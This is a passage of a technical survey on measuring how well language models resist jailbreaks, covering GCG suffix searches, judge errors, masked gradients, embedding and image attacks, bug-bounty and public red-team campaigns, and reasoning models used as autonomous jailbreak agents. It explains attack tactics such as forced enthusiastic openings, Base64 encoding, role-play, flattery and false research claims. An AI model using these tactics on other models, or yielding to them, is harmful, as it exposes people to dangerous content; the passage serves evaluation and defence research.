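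*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares phrase matching with GPT-4o's judgement of whether a reply was harmful. It uses AdvBench and a set of harmful coding requests, and averages ten runs of the attack.

| Model | Requests | ASR by phrase matching | ASR by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Coding | 92.7% | 66.1% |
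| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coding | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench | not usable | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Coding | not usable | 12.3% |

Phrase matching failed on GPT-OSS-20B because that model's reasoning text rarely contains a stock refusal. On the other models, it gave attack success rates 17 to 31 percentage points higher than GPT-4o did as a judge. An improved search can also raise the success rate a poor judge reports without producing more harm. Tan and colleagues tried a version of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape dead ends. Its success rate against Llama rose to 73.6% by phrase matching but stayed about the same when GPT-4o was the judge.

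Tan and colleagues' data cannot establish their conclusion that larger models resist GCG better. The three models come from different developers, so they differ in many ways besides size. The search was also small, with 200 steps of 100 candidates, or about 8% of the standard budget. If larger models need longer searches, a small budget would produce the same trend even if all three models were equally vulnerable. The 4.0% success rate is also an average per run. If the runs were independent and all requests equally hard, at least one of the ten runs would succeed on about a third of requests.

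A language-model judge can also go wrong when the text it reads includes the suffix. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) describes a GCG attack on a classifier used as a judge. With only 50 steps of 32 candidates each, the attack reversed 21 of 30 confident, correct "harmful" verdicts. A suffix made for the target model is less likely to fool the judge, but it could do so by accident. Testers can avoid this risk by showing the judge only the original request and the reply.

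Finally, the tester can require the prompt to be fluent. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is high for gibberish. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that rejects high-perplexity prompts. The filter cut GCG's success against Vicuna-13B from 71% to 9%. It made no difference to the genetic-search version of AutoDAN, which writes readable text and still succeeded 49% of the time. If the deployed system has such a filter, a test without a fluency limit will count attacks that the filter would have stopped. If the question is about the model itself, the limit only excludes prompts that might make the model fail.

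### How far one suffix reaches

A suffix that works on many requests is more dangerous than one that works on a single request, because an attacker can run the search once and share the result. It is also stronger evidence about the model, because a string that defeats refusal on unrelated subjects probably interferes with something those refusals have in common.

A suffix optimized on one request can work on many others, though researchers once assumed this required optimizing it on many requests. Huang and colleagues made 50 suffixes, each for a different request, and tried every suffix on every request. On Llama-2, 34% of the suffixes worked on the request GCG had optimized them for, while the best single suffix worked on 88% of all 50 requests. On Llama-3, the figures were 2% and 18%. Because the researchers chose the best suffix by its results on these same requests, it would probably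 do somewhat worse on new ones. Fewer than a tenth of the suffixes were this broadly effective.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that 350 GCG suffixes varied greatly in how many requests they worked on, and that those that worked on more also dominated the model's attention more.

Transfer across models varies even more, so a low rate on one model is weak evidence about the rate on another. Xiao and colleagues tested their improved suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat on models that were not used in the search. The ASR was 93% on Mistral-7B, 81% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 57% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 7% on Gemma-7B.

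An attacker can also make up for weak suffixes by trying many. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a small generator on 1,686 successful GCG suffixes from three models and used it to attack a fourth, Llama-2-13B. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any sampled suffix worked.

| Suffixes tried per request | Measured ASR | ASR if every try had an independent 5% chance |
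|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The measured rates are close to the simple calculation at first and then fall below it, as expected if some requests are harder than others. Generating 100 suffixes took 0.04 seconds, while a GCG search took about six minutes per request.

### What a success shows

One confirmed success proves that the model fails to refuse at least one input, however strange the input and however much computing power the search took.

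A successful optimization attack doesn't show that the suffix would come up in normal use. Du and colleagues calculate that a 20-token suffix for Llama-3 has more than 10^100 possible values, and the successful ones are mostly gibberish that no ordinary user would type. But someone who wants to misuse the model can copy a published suffix. For a developer worried about misuse, whether that suffix works on the deployed model matters more than the chance of someone typing it by accident.

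A success also doesn't show that the answer is useful. GCG's loss rewards only the opening of the reply, and an automatic judge may accept whatever follows. Rajput and Subramanyam compared SALSA with a rival attack on Mistral-7B, where both reached an ASR of 100%. Four researchers rated 20 successful replies from each attack on a scale of 1 to 5. Replies to SALSA's suffixes averaged 4.62 for relevance and 4.26 for harmfulness, while replies to the rival's suffixes averaged 3.62 and 3.79.

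Even a stricter judge can accept an answer with little useful content. One harmful reply that Tan and colleagues print is a script for deleting a server's audit logs. The part they show has placeholders for the address, username and password, and calls functions that it doesn't define. GPT-OSS-20B should have refused, so the reply is evidence about its safety training, but it would hardly help an attacker.

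### Why a failure often shows little

An attack that fails is informative only if it would probably have succeeded had there been something to find. Let d be the probability that the attack finds a working input when one exists. The likelihood ratio for a failed attack, comparing the hypothesis that no working input exists with the hypothesis that one does, is:

P(failure | none exists) / P(failure | one exists) = 1 / (1 − d)

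Carlini and colleagues measured d for the attacks of early 2023 using GPT-2, a model small enough to search by brute force. They put up to a million random token sequences in front of a passage from Wikipedia and recorded what the model predicted next. Some sequences led to a token that appeared only about once in a million tries. The researchers then used two attack algorithms, ARCA and GBDA, to look for any sequence that produced the same token. A solution always existed, but ARCA found one in 11.1% of cases and GBDA in 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA still succeeded in only 30.6% of cases and GBDA in 9.5%.

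If an attack with d = 0.111 fails, the likelihood ratio in favor of no working input existing is about 1.12. A tester who started at 50% would end up 53% confident that none exists. That confidence would be 59% at d = 0.306 and about 91% at d = 0.9. These figures assume that the attack does as well on harmful requests as on the test cases, which is uncertain because making GPT-2 produce a rare word is a different task from defeating refusal.

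GCG is much stronger than ARCA or GBDA, but it also misses many failures. Huang and colleagues' results put an upper limit on its d. On Llama-2, the best single suffix broke 88% of requests, so at least that many were breakable. Searches run separately for each request succeeded on 34%. GCG therefore found a working suffix for at most 39% of the breakable requests (34 out of 88). On Llama-3, the limit is 11% (2 out of 18), no better than ARCA's result on GPT-2.

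If GCG always found the best suffix for each request, no suffix made for another request could achieve a lower loss. Huang and colleagues conclude that the searches are far from optimal. Repeating them with ten random seeds gave quite different results, and some requests produced better suffixes than others. The evidence does not quite prove their conclusion, because the suffix with the lowest loss may not be the one most likely to produce harm. This hardly matters to a tester, because GCG still failed on requests that a known suffix could break.

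*Claudini* includes a more recent test with a known solution. The task was to make a model output ten random tokens using a 15-token suffix. A short instruction to repeat the ten tokens is enough, and one agent found this shortcut within eight attempts. Its loss on Qwen-2.5-7B was 0.04, compared with an average of 7.62 for GCG. Among the agents that did not use the shortcut, the best algorithm reached 0.24. Random tokens are a harder target than a natural opening sentence, so GCG's record on jailbreaks is better than this. But the result shows that its search can stop far short of a solution that is simple to state.

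Before reporting a low ASR, a tester should therefore run the same attack, with the same settings, on a model known to be vulnerable. If GCG gets 20% on Llama-2, where others have reached 88%, then a rate near zero on a new model is weak evidence that the model is robust.

### Masked gradients

A defence can also stop the search from finding failures without removing them. Suppose an image classifier rounds each pixel to one of a few levels before processing the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction to follow, even though a larger change would still fool the classifier. Researchers call this masking or obfuscating the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in the title of a 2018 paper that obfuscated gradients "give a false sense of security".

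Language models can have the same problem. Huang and colleagues suggest it as one reason why GCG did worse on a request when it optimized for that request directly. Du and colleagues' defence, TrapSuffix, sets out to mislead the search. They chose 100 "trap" suffixes from tokens that are rare in ordinary text and fine-tuned the model towards four effects:

- Adding a trap token lowers the attacker's loss compared with similar suffixes, so the search moves towards it.
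- The loss stays too high for a jailbreak, so the search gets stuck there.
- The gradient ranks trap tokens above all others, so they come first on the attacker's shortlist.
- The model answers a trap suffix with harmless text instead of a refusal, so an attack that stops once refusals disappear stops too early.

The average ASR of five attacks on three models fell from 53% to 1%. However, Du and colleagues counted a jailbreak as a failure if the suffix contained trap tokens, because the developer could then trace the attack. Of the 1,500 attempts, 124 produced a working jailbreak, and 109 of those were traceable. If the traceable jailbreaks are counted as successes, the ASR was about 8%.

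GCG still found nothing on 25 requests when Du and colleagues barred it from using any trap token. They attribute this to their training, which created a rough landscape full of false low points. That would explain the failed search even if the number of harmful inputs had not changed. Some of the five attacks don't use gradients, but all of them follow a score that the training had reshaped. Du and colleagues did not try a jailbreak written by a person, which needs no such score.

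One way to check for masking is to look for attacks that do better with less access. Huang and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3 hardened with a defence known as circuit breakers. GCG, with full access to the hardened model's weights, succeeded on 2.5% of requests. A single suffix optimized on the ordinary Llama-3 succeeded on 25%, and with 50 such suffixes to try, the figure rose to 65%. The researchers had also improved the optimization objective, so masking may not explain the whole gap. But an attacker with access to a model should do at least as well as one without it, so the white-box result is too low when the attacker without access does better.

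### Attacking the embeddings directly

Much of GCG's difficulty comes from having to choose whole tokens. A model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before doing anything else with it. In an embedding attack, the tester skips the tokens and adjusts those numbers directly:

minimize −log p(t | x, E) over all E in R^(m×d)

Here E is a set of m vectors, each with d numbers, that replaces the suffix. For Llama-2-7B, d is 4,096, so replacing a 20-token suffix gives 81,920 adjustable numbers. These can change by any small amount, so the search can use ordinary gradient descent, without a shortlist or swaps.

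A chat user couldn't run this attack, because a chat interface accepts text and almost none of these vectors correspond to a token. Someone who runs the model on their own computer could, but they could also write the start of the reply or retrain the model.

Carlini and colleagues ran a closely related attack through images, which some models convert into vectors and feed in beside the word embeddings. They adjusted the pixels by gradient descent for up to 500 steps to make the model begin its reply with a chosen toxic phrase, and they succeeded every time on all four models they tried. One of these, Mini GPT-4, passes the image to an unmodified Vicuna, on which the text attacks of the time had succeeded in at most 8% of attempts. Vicuna had seemed resistant because searching over words is difficult. Many chatbots accept images, so users can carry out this form of the attack if they have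 the weights or an image that transfers.

Every 20-token suffix corresponds to a sequence of 20 vectors, so an embedding attack searches a larger space that contains all the suffixes. If no vectors work, no suffix of that length can work either. A failed embedding attack is therefore better evidence of robustness than a failed GCG run, although masked gradients can also cause this search to miss vectors that work.

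A successful attack on the input vectors is weaker evidence than a successful GCG attack, because there may be no text with the same effect. Turning vectors back into words is hard. PEZ and GBDA, which search over continuous stand-ins for tokens before choosing real ones, failed on every individual request that Zou and colleagues tried on Llama-2. The vectors also have so many adjustable numbers that they may supply the harmful words themselves instead of releasing something the model had learned to withhold. A tester can look for this by checking whether the reply goes on to give harmful details that were not in the target text.

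## Running human red-teaming and reading the result

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Human red-teamers have no gradient to follow, so they start from ideas about where safety training is likely to fail. Wei and colleagues described two kinds of failure and showed that popular jailbreaks of 2023 exploited them.

### Why readable jailbreaks work

A safety-trained model has also learned to continue ordinary text and to follow instructions. In the first failure, which Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, a prompt sets these goals against safety. For example, an attacker tells the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic sentence. The instruction looks harmless, so training favours following it. The opening then makes a refusal less likely, as a prefill would, though here the model writes the opening itself.

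The second failure is mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model can learn abilities that safety training never covered. For instance, it may learn from web text how to read Base64 without ever seeing a refusal of a request written in Base64.

To test these explanations, Wei and colleagues tried each attack on 32 harmful requests, then changed the feature that supposedly made it work. These are the results for GPT-4:

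| Attack | ASR | Changed version | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an enthusiastic opening | 22% | Ask for "Hello!" instead | 6% |
| Forbid the usual phrases of a refusal | 25% | Reverse the rules | 0% |
| Encode the request and ask for an encoded answer | 34% | Encode only the request | 9% |

Every attack became weaker, as the explanations predict, but the samples are small; the first drop is from seven requests to two. The researchers also had no access to GPT-4's training data or internal workings, so they could confirm their account only indirectly.

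Comparing models gives better evidence for mismatched generalization. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the Base64 requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear, because it could not follow the encoding. GPT-4 could follow it and answered 34%. The more capable model was easier to attack this way because it had an ability that its safety training did not fully cover.

Training against one kind of jailbreak can also leave a model vulnerable to others. AIM, a popular role-play prompt, worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and none of those to Claude v1.3. Claude even refused a harmless request inside the same kind of role-play, which suggests that it had learned to reject the format. A red team that used only role-play would have found no failures, yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks that Wei and colleagues tried on Claude succeeded.

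Combining simple attacks made them much stronger. The best combination, which drew on both failures, worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, found a similar effect in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. A table contrasting good and bad examples produced harmful content in one of seven categories of request. When they also asked the model to rate its own confidence, it did so in five. They attribute this to mismatched generalization, but the table is presented as teaching material, which they list elsewhere as a way of exploiting competing objectives. Their attack success rates of 14.3% and 71.4% are shares of categories (one and five out of seven), so they reveal little about how often the attack works.

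The two failures are evidence that alignment is shallow in different ways. If a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Base64, its harm recognition depends on the form of the request. If it recognises the harm but complies because of an instruction about style, its tendency to refuse is weak compared with its other tendencies.

Zeng and colleagues' persuasion study, from early 2024, is now dated. They fine-tuned a model to persuade the target model. Since then, attackers have moved from single rewritten prompts to long conversations, which general-purpose models can conduct without special training. Some developers have also added separate classifiers that check the conversation for harmful content and can block an answer even if the attacker has persuaded the model to give it.

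### Setting the rules of a campaign

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers are unusually well documented. These separate models check the user's input and the assistant's output, and block exchanges they classify as harmful. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Participants looked for a single jailbreak that would make the guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found one, but the strength of that evidence depends on the bounty's rules.

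The researchers received 800 applications, invited 405 people and estimated that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. One successful tester is enough to break a system, so the best tester matters more than the average. If one person in a hundred has the necessary skill, a random group of 20 has an 18% chance of including such a person, and a group of 183 has an 84% chance. A small or inexperienced team therefore makes a system look stronger than it is. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for one later version of the system, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

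A short deadline can also hide weaknesses. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a guarded Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. A five-day test would therefore have recorded no successes, though Anthropic judged one of the four participants' jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

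Some human attacks need several turns. Bounty participants often began with harmless questions and escalated gradually, and Shida and colleagues cite Scale AI's work on multi-turn human jailbreaks. A test that allows only one message would miss such attacks. But each extra turn is another chance for a harmful reply, so ASR per conversation can rise with the number of turns even if no single reply is more likely to be harmful.

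Testers who know more about the defence are more likely to break it. Sharma and colleagues told participants how the system was built. For most of the programme, participants could also learn which of their answers had passed and try again. A real attacker gets no such feedback and may have to follow an answer's instructions to find out whether they work. A failure to break the system is more impressive when testers have this help. The public test also favoured attackers because Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged all week, while a company can update a deployed system when it notices an attack.

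Money affects both how hard people try and what they try to achieve. The bounty paid up to $15,000 per report, but an answer qualified once it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so participants had little reason to improve it further. For later systems, Anthropic raised the maximum to $35,000, added a bonus for more detailed answers and paid less for jailbreaks that covered fewer questions. The last change may have discouraged people from developing narrower attacks, which would make the newer systems look safer. Anthropic announced prizes on the third day of the public test, so money as well as time may have contributed to the late successes. Prize funds have since grown. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports a $300,000 fund for a contest to jailbreak leading companies' models.

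The defence's settings can distort the result too. The system in the original bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so part of its resistance came from blocking far too much. A later version described by Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05%. Because a system that refuses everything would pass any jailbreak test, a campaign report should always give the refusal rate on ordinary traffic.

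### Checking claimed successes

Sharma and colleagues graded testers' answers against those of a model without safeguards. They listed the key information in that model's answers and counted a tester's answer as a success if it scored at least half as well. By this standard, nine of the 113 reports contained successful answers to more than six of the ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, no report contained more than five.

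One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. It depended on a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the text. The bug was a real flaw in the system that an attacker could have exploited, but it was not evidence that the classifier had failed to detect harmful text.

Automatic graders also make mistakes in the other direction. During the public test, Anthropic's grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of submissions for one question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Most affected users resubmitted, so these errors probably changed little, but they could matter in a campaign that allows only one attempt.

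A jailbreak can also make the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two jailbreaks that scatter the request through a longer text and disguise the answer. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. An answer can therefore look detailed enough to pass and still contain errors that would make an attacker fail.

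### Measuring the time to a jailbreak

Determined experts usually jailbreak a model eventually, so some testers report how long it takes them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, adds comparisons within and between systems.

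| Comparison | Less resistant | More resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One system, on other harmful requests and on biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent systems from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first row shows a roughly 40-fold increase, but the two times cover different work. The expert found and applied an already public attack on the older system, while the team had to invent one for the newer system. The increase therefore shows that using a public attack no longer worked, and the newer system might be jailbroken in minutes once someone publishes the new method. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The institute also expects that novices would need far longer than its experts, and warns that a model's compliance doesn't show whether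 the information it gives is accurate.

The time an attack takes is weak evidence about the model's values. The institute attributes most differences in resistance to how much developers invest in defences, which often include classifiers built for a particular kind of misuse. A dedicated classifier is a simpler explanation for a gap of five hours against ten minutes than a model that cares more about preventing biological attacks than other harms. Anthropic reports that Claude alone blocked 14% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, while Claude with classifiers blocked over 95%. To learn about the model itself, a tester would have to repeat the attacks with the classifiers switched off.

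The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). This is evidence that better understanding isn't enough to make models resist jailbreaks, because if it were, more capable models should be much harder to break. The evidence is only moderate, since GPQA is an imperfect measure of whether a model understands a manipulative conversation.

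### Counting the hours that found nothing

Reported times to a jailbreak usually cover only the testers who succeeded, which makes a system look easier to break than it was for the whole group. In the public test of Constitutional Classifiers, 339 participants who had passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours and produced one clearly universal jailbreak. All 13,960 users together spent more than 10,000 hours.

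Total hours also help when nobody succeeds. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of finding none in T hours is:

P(none) = e^(−λT)

The probability of finding nothing in T hours is 5% when λ = 3/T, so zero finds in that time gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T. Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours of effort in the bounty, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. At 3,000 hours, the upper limit on the rate is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The calculation treats all testers as equally skilled, so it describes what a similar group would probably achieve, though one exceptional expert could be much faster.

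Cunningham and colleagues also compare systems by the number of attempts. They count a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk finds | Finds per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads the output together with the input | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
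| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one for suspicious exchanges | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| A check on the model's activations, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The last system looks nearly four times as resistant as the first, but that estimate rests on a single find and could owe much to luck. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 finds on average, and if finds are independent, the chance of seeing one or none would be 12%. Anthropic also changed the questions, the rewards and the guarded model between tests, so the improvement is likely but its size is uncertain.

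Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system and made one high-risk find. That find took 30 hours, slightly less than the third system's average of 33 hours per find. An evaluator who reported only the 30 hours would hide how rarely anyone succeeded.

Specialists could still break new systems quickly in 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Six hours is close to the seven needed for biological misuse a year earlier, but the two results cover different subjects and systems, so they don't show that progress has stopped.

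According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 states that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the reported attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

Testers can instead measure what a jailbreak costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports tests of four models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Cost makes human and automated attacks easier to compare, because it can include both wages and computing. But the results apply only to the attacks and budget in the test, and the institute's pre-release results for GPT-5.6 suggest that other experts might have got further.

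### Deceived, persuaded or asked something ambiguous

Even a confirmed success may have several explanations. Take Wei and colleagues' mild example, a question about how to cut down a stop sign. A user who wants to vandalise the sign could get help in at least three ways:

- **Deception:** The user claims to work for the road department, and the model believes it.
- **Persuasion:** The user argues that traffic signs are an abuse of power, and the model helps although it knows the user plans vandalism.
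- **Ambiguity:** The user asks which saw cuts through a steel post and never mentions a sign.

A jailbreak is direct evidence that a model's values are unstable only when it works by persuasion. A deceived model has misjudged the facts, and a model that answers an ambiguous request may not have made a mistake. A developer may still want to prevent all three, because the outcome is the same in each case.

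Ambiguity was common in Anthropic's bounty. In many of the most successful reports, participants replaced the dangerous part of a question with general, harmless-sounding words. In others, they asked for very long answers, which were more likely to contain items on the grader's list. Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants had mainly exploited the grading rather than defeating the classifiers.

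A test on a random tenth of the participants' prompts supports this. A model trained only to be helpful, with no safety training, gave successful answers to just 16% of them, and a safety-trained model to 14%. Refusals cannot explain why the first model failed on the other 84%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that participants had changed the meaning of the questions so much that even a willing model no longer gave the harmful information. Testers should therefore also run every claimed jailbreak on a model without safety training, to see how much harmful information the prompt draws out when the model isn't trained to refuse.

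*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, by Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), recommends scoring the user's request separately from the model's response, and agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing. This matters most in computer security, where defenders and attackers use the same tools. In the paper's tests on 1,849 cyber prompts, violation rates ranged from under 1% for the two best models to 44% for the leading open-weight model. A different line between helpful and harmful code would change all of these rates.

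### Controls that separate the explanations

A tester can change one part of the prompt at a time and see whether the model still helps. In the stop sign example, the explanations predict different results:

| Change to the prompt | Deceived | Persuaded | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove any false claim or argument | Refuses | Refuses | Helps |
| Keep the prompt, but add a reliable statement that the user plans vandalism | Refuses | Helps | Refuses |

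If the model helps both times, neither the claim nor the argument was necessary. Something else, such as an encoding or a demand for a certain style, probably got past its refusals.

The tester can also supply the same context truthfully. Many systems let the business that runs a chatbot give the model instructions that users can't change. The tester could use these to confirm in one run that the user works for the road department, and to deny it in another. Suppose the model helps 80% of the time when only the user makes the claim, 85% when the business confirms it and 10% when the business denies it. The model is then responding to the facts, and deception is a good explanation for why the original jailbreak worked. If the model still helps 80% of the time after the denial, it wasn't relying on the claim.

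The added statement may cause refusals simply because it contains alarming words. To check, the tester can add a sentence that uses similar words but is irrelevant to the request, such as one saying that somebody else vandalised a sign last year. If the model also refuses after this sentence, it is reacting to the vocabulary.

Another control is to show the model the exchange in a new conversation and ask what the user probably wants, whether the claim is believable, and whether helping would be right if the claim were true. If the model judges the claim unbelievable and the request harmful, it is less likely that the model was simply deceived. But this shows only that it can recognise the harm, not that it did so while answering. Asking in the original conversation is closer to that moment, but the model has already helped by then and may defend its answer.

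These controls are only a proposal, so a tester should first try them on cases where the cause is known. For example, the tester could instruct a model to believe anything users say about their jobs, then claim a false job. If the controls don't identify that as deception, they will not be reliable on harder cases.

### Social engineering without a person

Models can now run these conversations themselves. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they reply, as attackers against nine target models, using 70 harmful requests. Each attacker received a request and general instructions for jailbreaking another model, then planned and held a ten-turn conversation on its own. Three language models scored the target's replies from 0 to 5. Only a 5, meaning detailed instructions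 that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

The overall ASR was 97.14%, meaning 68 of the 70 requests succeeded in at least one pairing of attacker and target. Each request was tried in 36 pairings, so the success rate for a single conversation is much lower. The results depended heavily on both the attacker and the target. As attackers, DeepSeek-R1 got at least one target to answer 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B managed only 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, or confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Its failures, like those of a weak search algorithm, are poor evidence that the targets were safe.

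Across the four attackers, DeepSeek-V3 gave a fully harmful answer to 90% of requests, GPT-4o to 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86%, or two requests. When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave such an answer to only 4.28%. The conversations clearly helped the attackers, but the comparison exaggerates how much. Each target had 40 chances to give a harmful reply to a request in the main experiment (four attackers with ten turns each) and only one in the direct test. Sending the plain request 40 times would have been a fairer control, especially since Struppek and colleagues found that repetition alone can jailbreak some models.

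The attacking models flattered the target or built rapport in about 85% of their messages, claimed an educational or research purpose in 69% and described a hypothetical situation in 66%. Most of these tactics came from the researchers' instructions. The researchers had to write those instructions only once, and an attacker with no skill in persuasion could reuse them.

The mixture of tactics also makes successful attacks hard to interpret. Claiming a false research purpose may deceive the target about the facts, a hypothetical situation may make the request ambiguous, and flattery does neither. Automation makes it easier to find out which tactic mattered. A tester could save each successful conversation up to the final message, remove or correct the false claim in that message, and sample the target's reply many times. False claims in earlier messages are harder to remove because the target's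 later replies already depend on them.

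## Comparing human and automated attackers on the same target

Several teams have tested human and automated attackers on the same targets, with conflicting results. Professional red-teamers did far better than algorithms in a 2024 study, and contest participants together outdid a search algorithm in 2025, but automated attacks did better in other data. Humans and algorithms have rarely worked under the same conditions, so raw success rates don't show which kind of attacker finds more jailbreaks.

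### Professional testers against six algorithms

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, compared red-teamers at the company Scale AI with six automated attacks. Both sides tried to get harmful answers to 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The targets were four hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

- RR, the open version of circuit breakers, turns the model's output into gibberish when its activations move towards harmful content.
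- CYGNET, a closed commercial system, also relies on circuit breaking.
- LAT (latent adversarial training) teaches the model to behave safely while the trainer disturbs its activations.
- DERTA teaches the model to refuse at later points in a reply, much like Qi and colleagues' recovery examples.

The testers used a chat interface and could hold conversations of any length, but they could not see the model's weights or probabilities or write any part of its reply. Each tester had 30 minutes per request. If the answer was only partly harmful, another tester started over. A reviewer checked every full success. If the reviewer rejected it, another tester tried the request, and another reviewer checked the result. An answer that passed review counted as a success only if GPT-4o also classified it as harmful.

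The automated attacks were GCG, AutoPrompt, PAIR, the genetic-search version of AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and Zero-Shot. They ran with default settings and attacked in a single turn. The pooled figure in the table counts a request as broken if any of the six attacks worked.

| Attacker | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| Six automated attacks, pooled | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0% (developers' own tests) |
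| Best single automated attack | 5.4% | 5.8% | 35.0% | 0% (developers' own tests) |

On the three open defences, people beat the pooled attacks by between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points.

CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR did, but people broke it more often, so a developer who relied on automated attacks would have chosen the system that was weaker against people. The human result is fairly solid, since the gap between 169 broken requests for CYGNET and 124 for RR is too large to put down to chance. The automated result is weaker evidence because Li and colleagues could not run the attacks on CYGNET themselves. They copied the 0% success rate from its developers' paper, and they warn against comparing it directly with the human result. Practice may also have helped people break CYGNET, since some testers' comments suggest that they had attacked RR first.

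RR and LAT allow a cleaner comparison because the same six automated attacks were run against both. GCG succeeded on 2.9% of requests to each, and the pooled automated rates were almost equal, but people succeeded on 75.4% of requests to LAT and 51.7% to RR. RR may have done better partly because it was inconvenient to attack. One gibberish reply spoiled the rest of a conversation, so testers had to restart, and they complained that harmless questions near a forbidden subject could trigger one.

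Human attackers also did better than automated ones against a model whose developers had tried to delete dangerous knowledge from it. On 43 biosecurity questions, the human attackers beat the pooled automated attacks by 25.6 points. They had no time limit per question in this test and spent 240 hours in total, an average of more than five hours per question.

### Algorithms that adapt to the defence

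The human testers adapted their tactics to each defence, but the algorithms ran without modification. Nasr and colleagues removed that difference in 2025 by tuning their attacks to 12 published defences. They used gradient search, reinforcement learning, a genetic search in which a language model proposes changes, and human attackers. For each defence, they chose the types of attack they thought most likely to succeed.

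Two of the 12 defences, RPO (Robust Prompt Optimization) and Circuit Breakers, deal mainly with jailbreaks. RPO adds optimized text to the prompt to discourage harmful replies. A reinforcement learning attack broke it on 98% of HarmBench requests, and an adapted GCG attack broke it on 96%. The reinforcement learning attack broke Circuit Breakers every time.

In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training wrote a prompt, received the target's reply and a score, and revised the prompt over five rounds. The researchers ran 32 sessions per request and updated the attacker's weights to favour whatever had scored well. The attacker also received the published description of the defence, and its score used the target's token probabilities, so it had more information than an ordinary chat user would.

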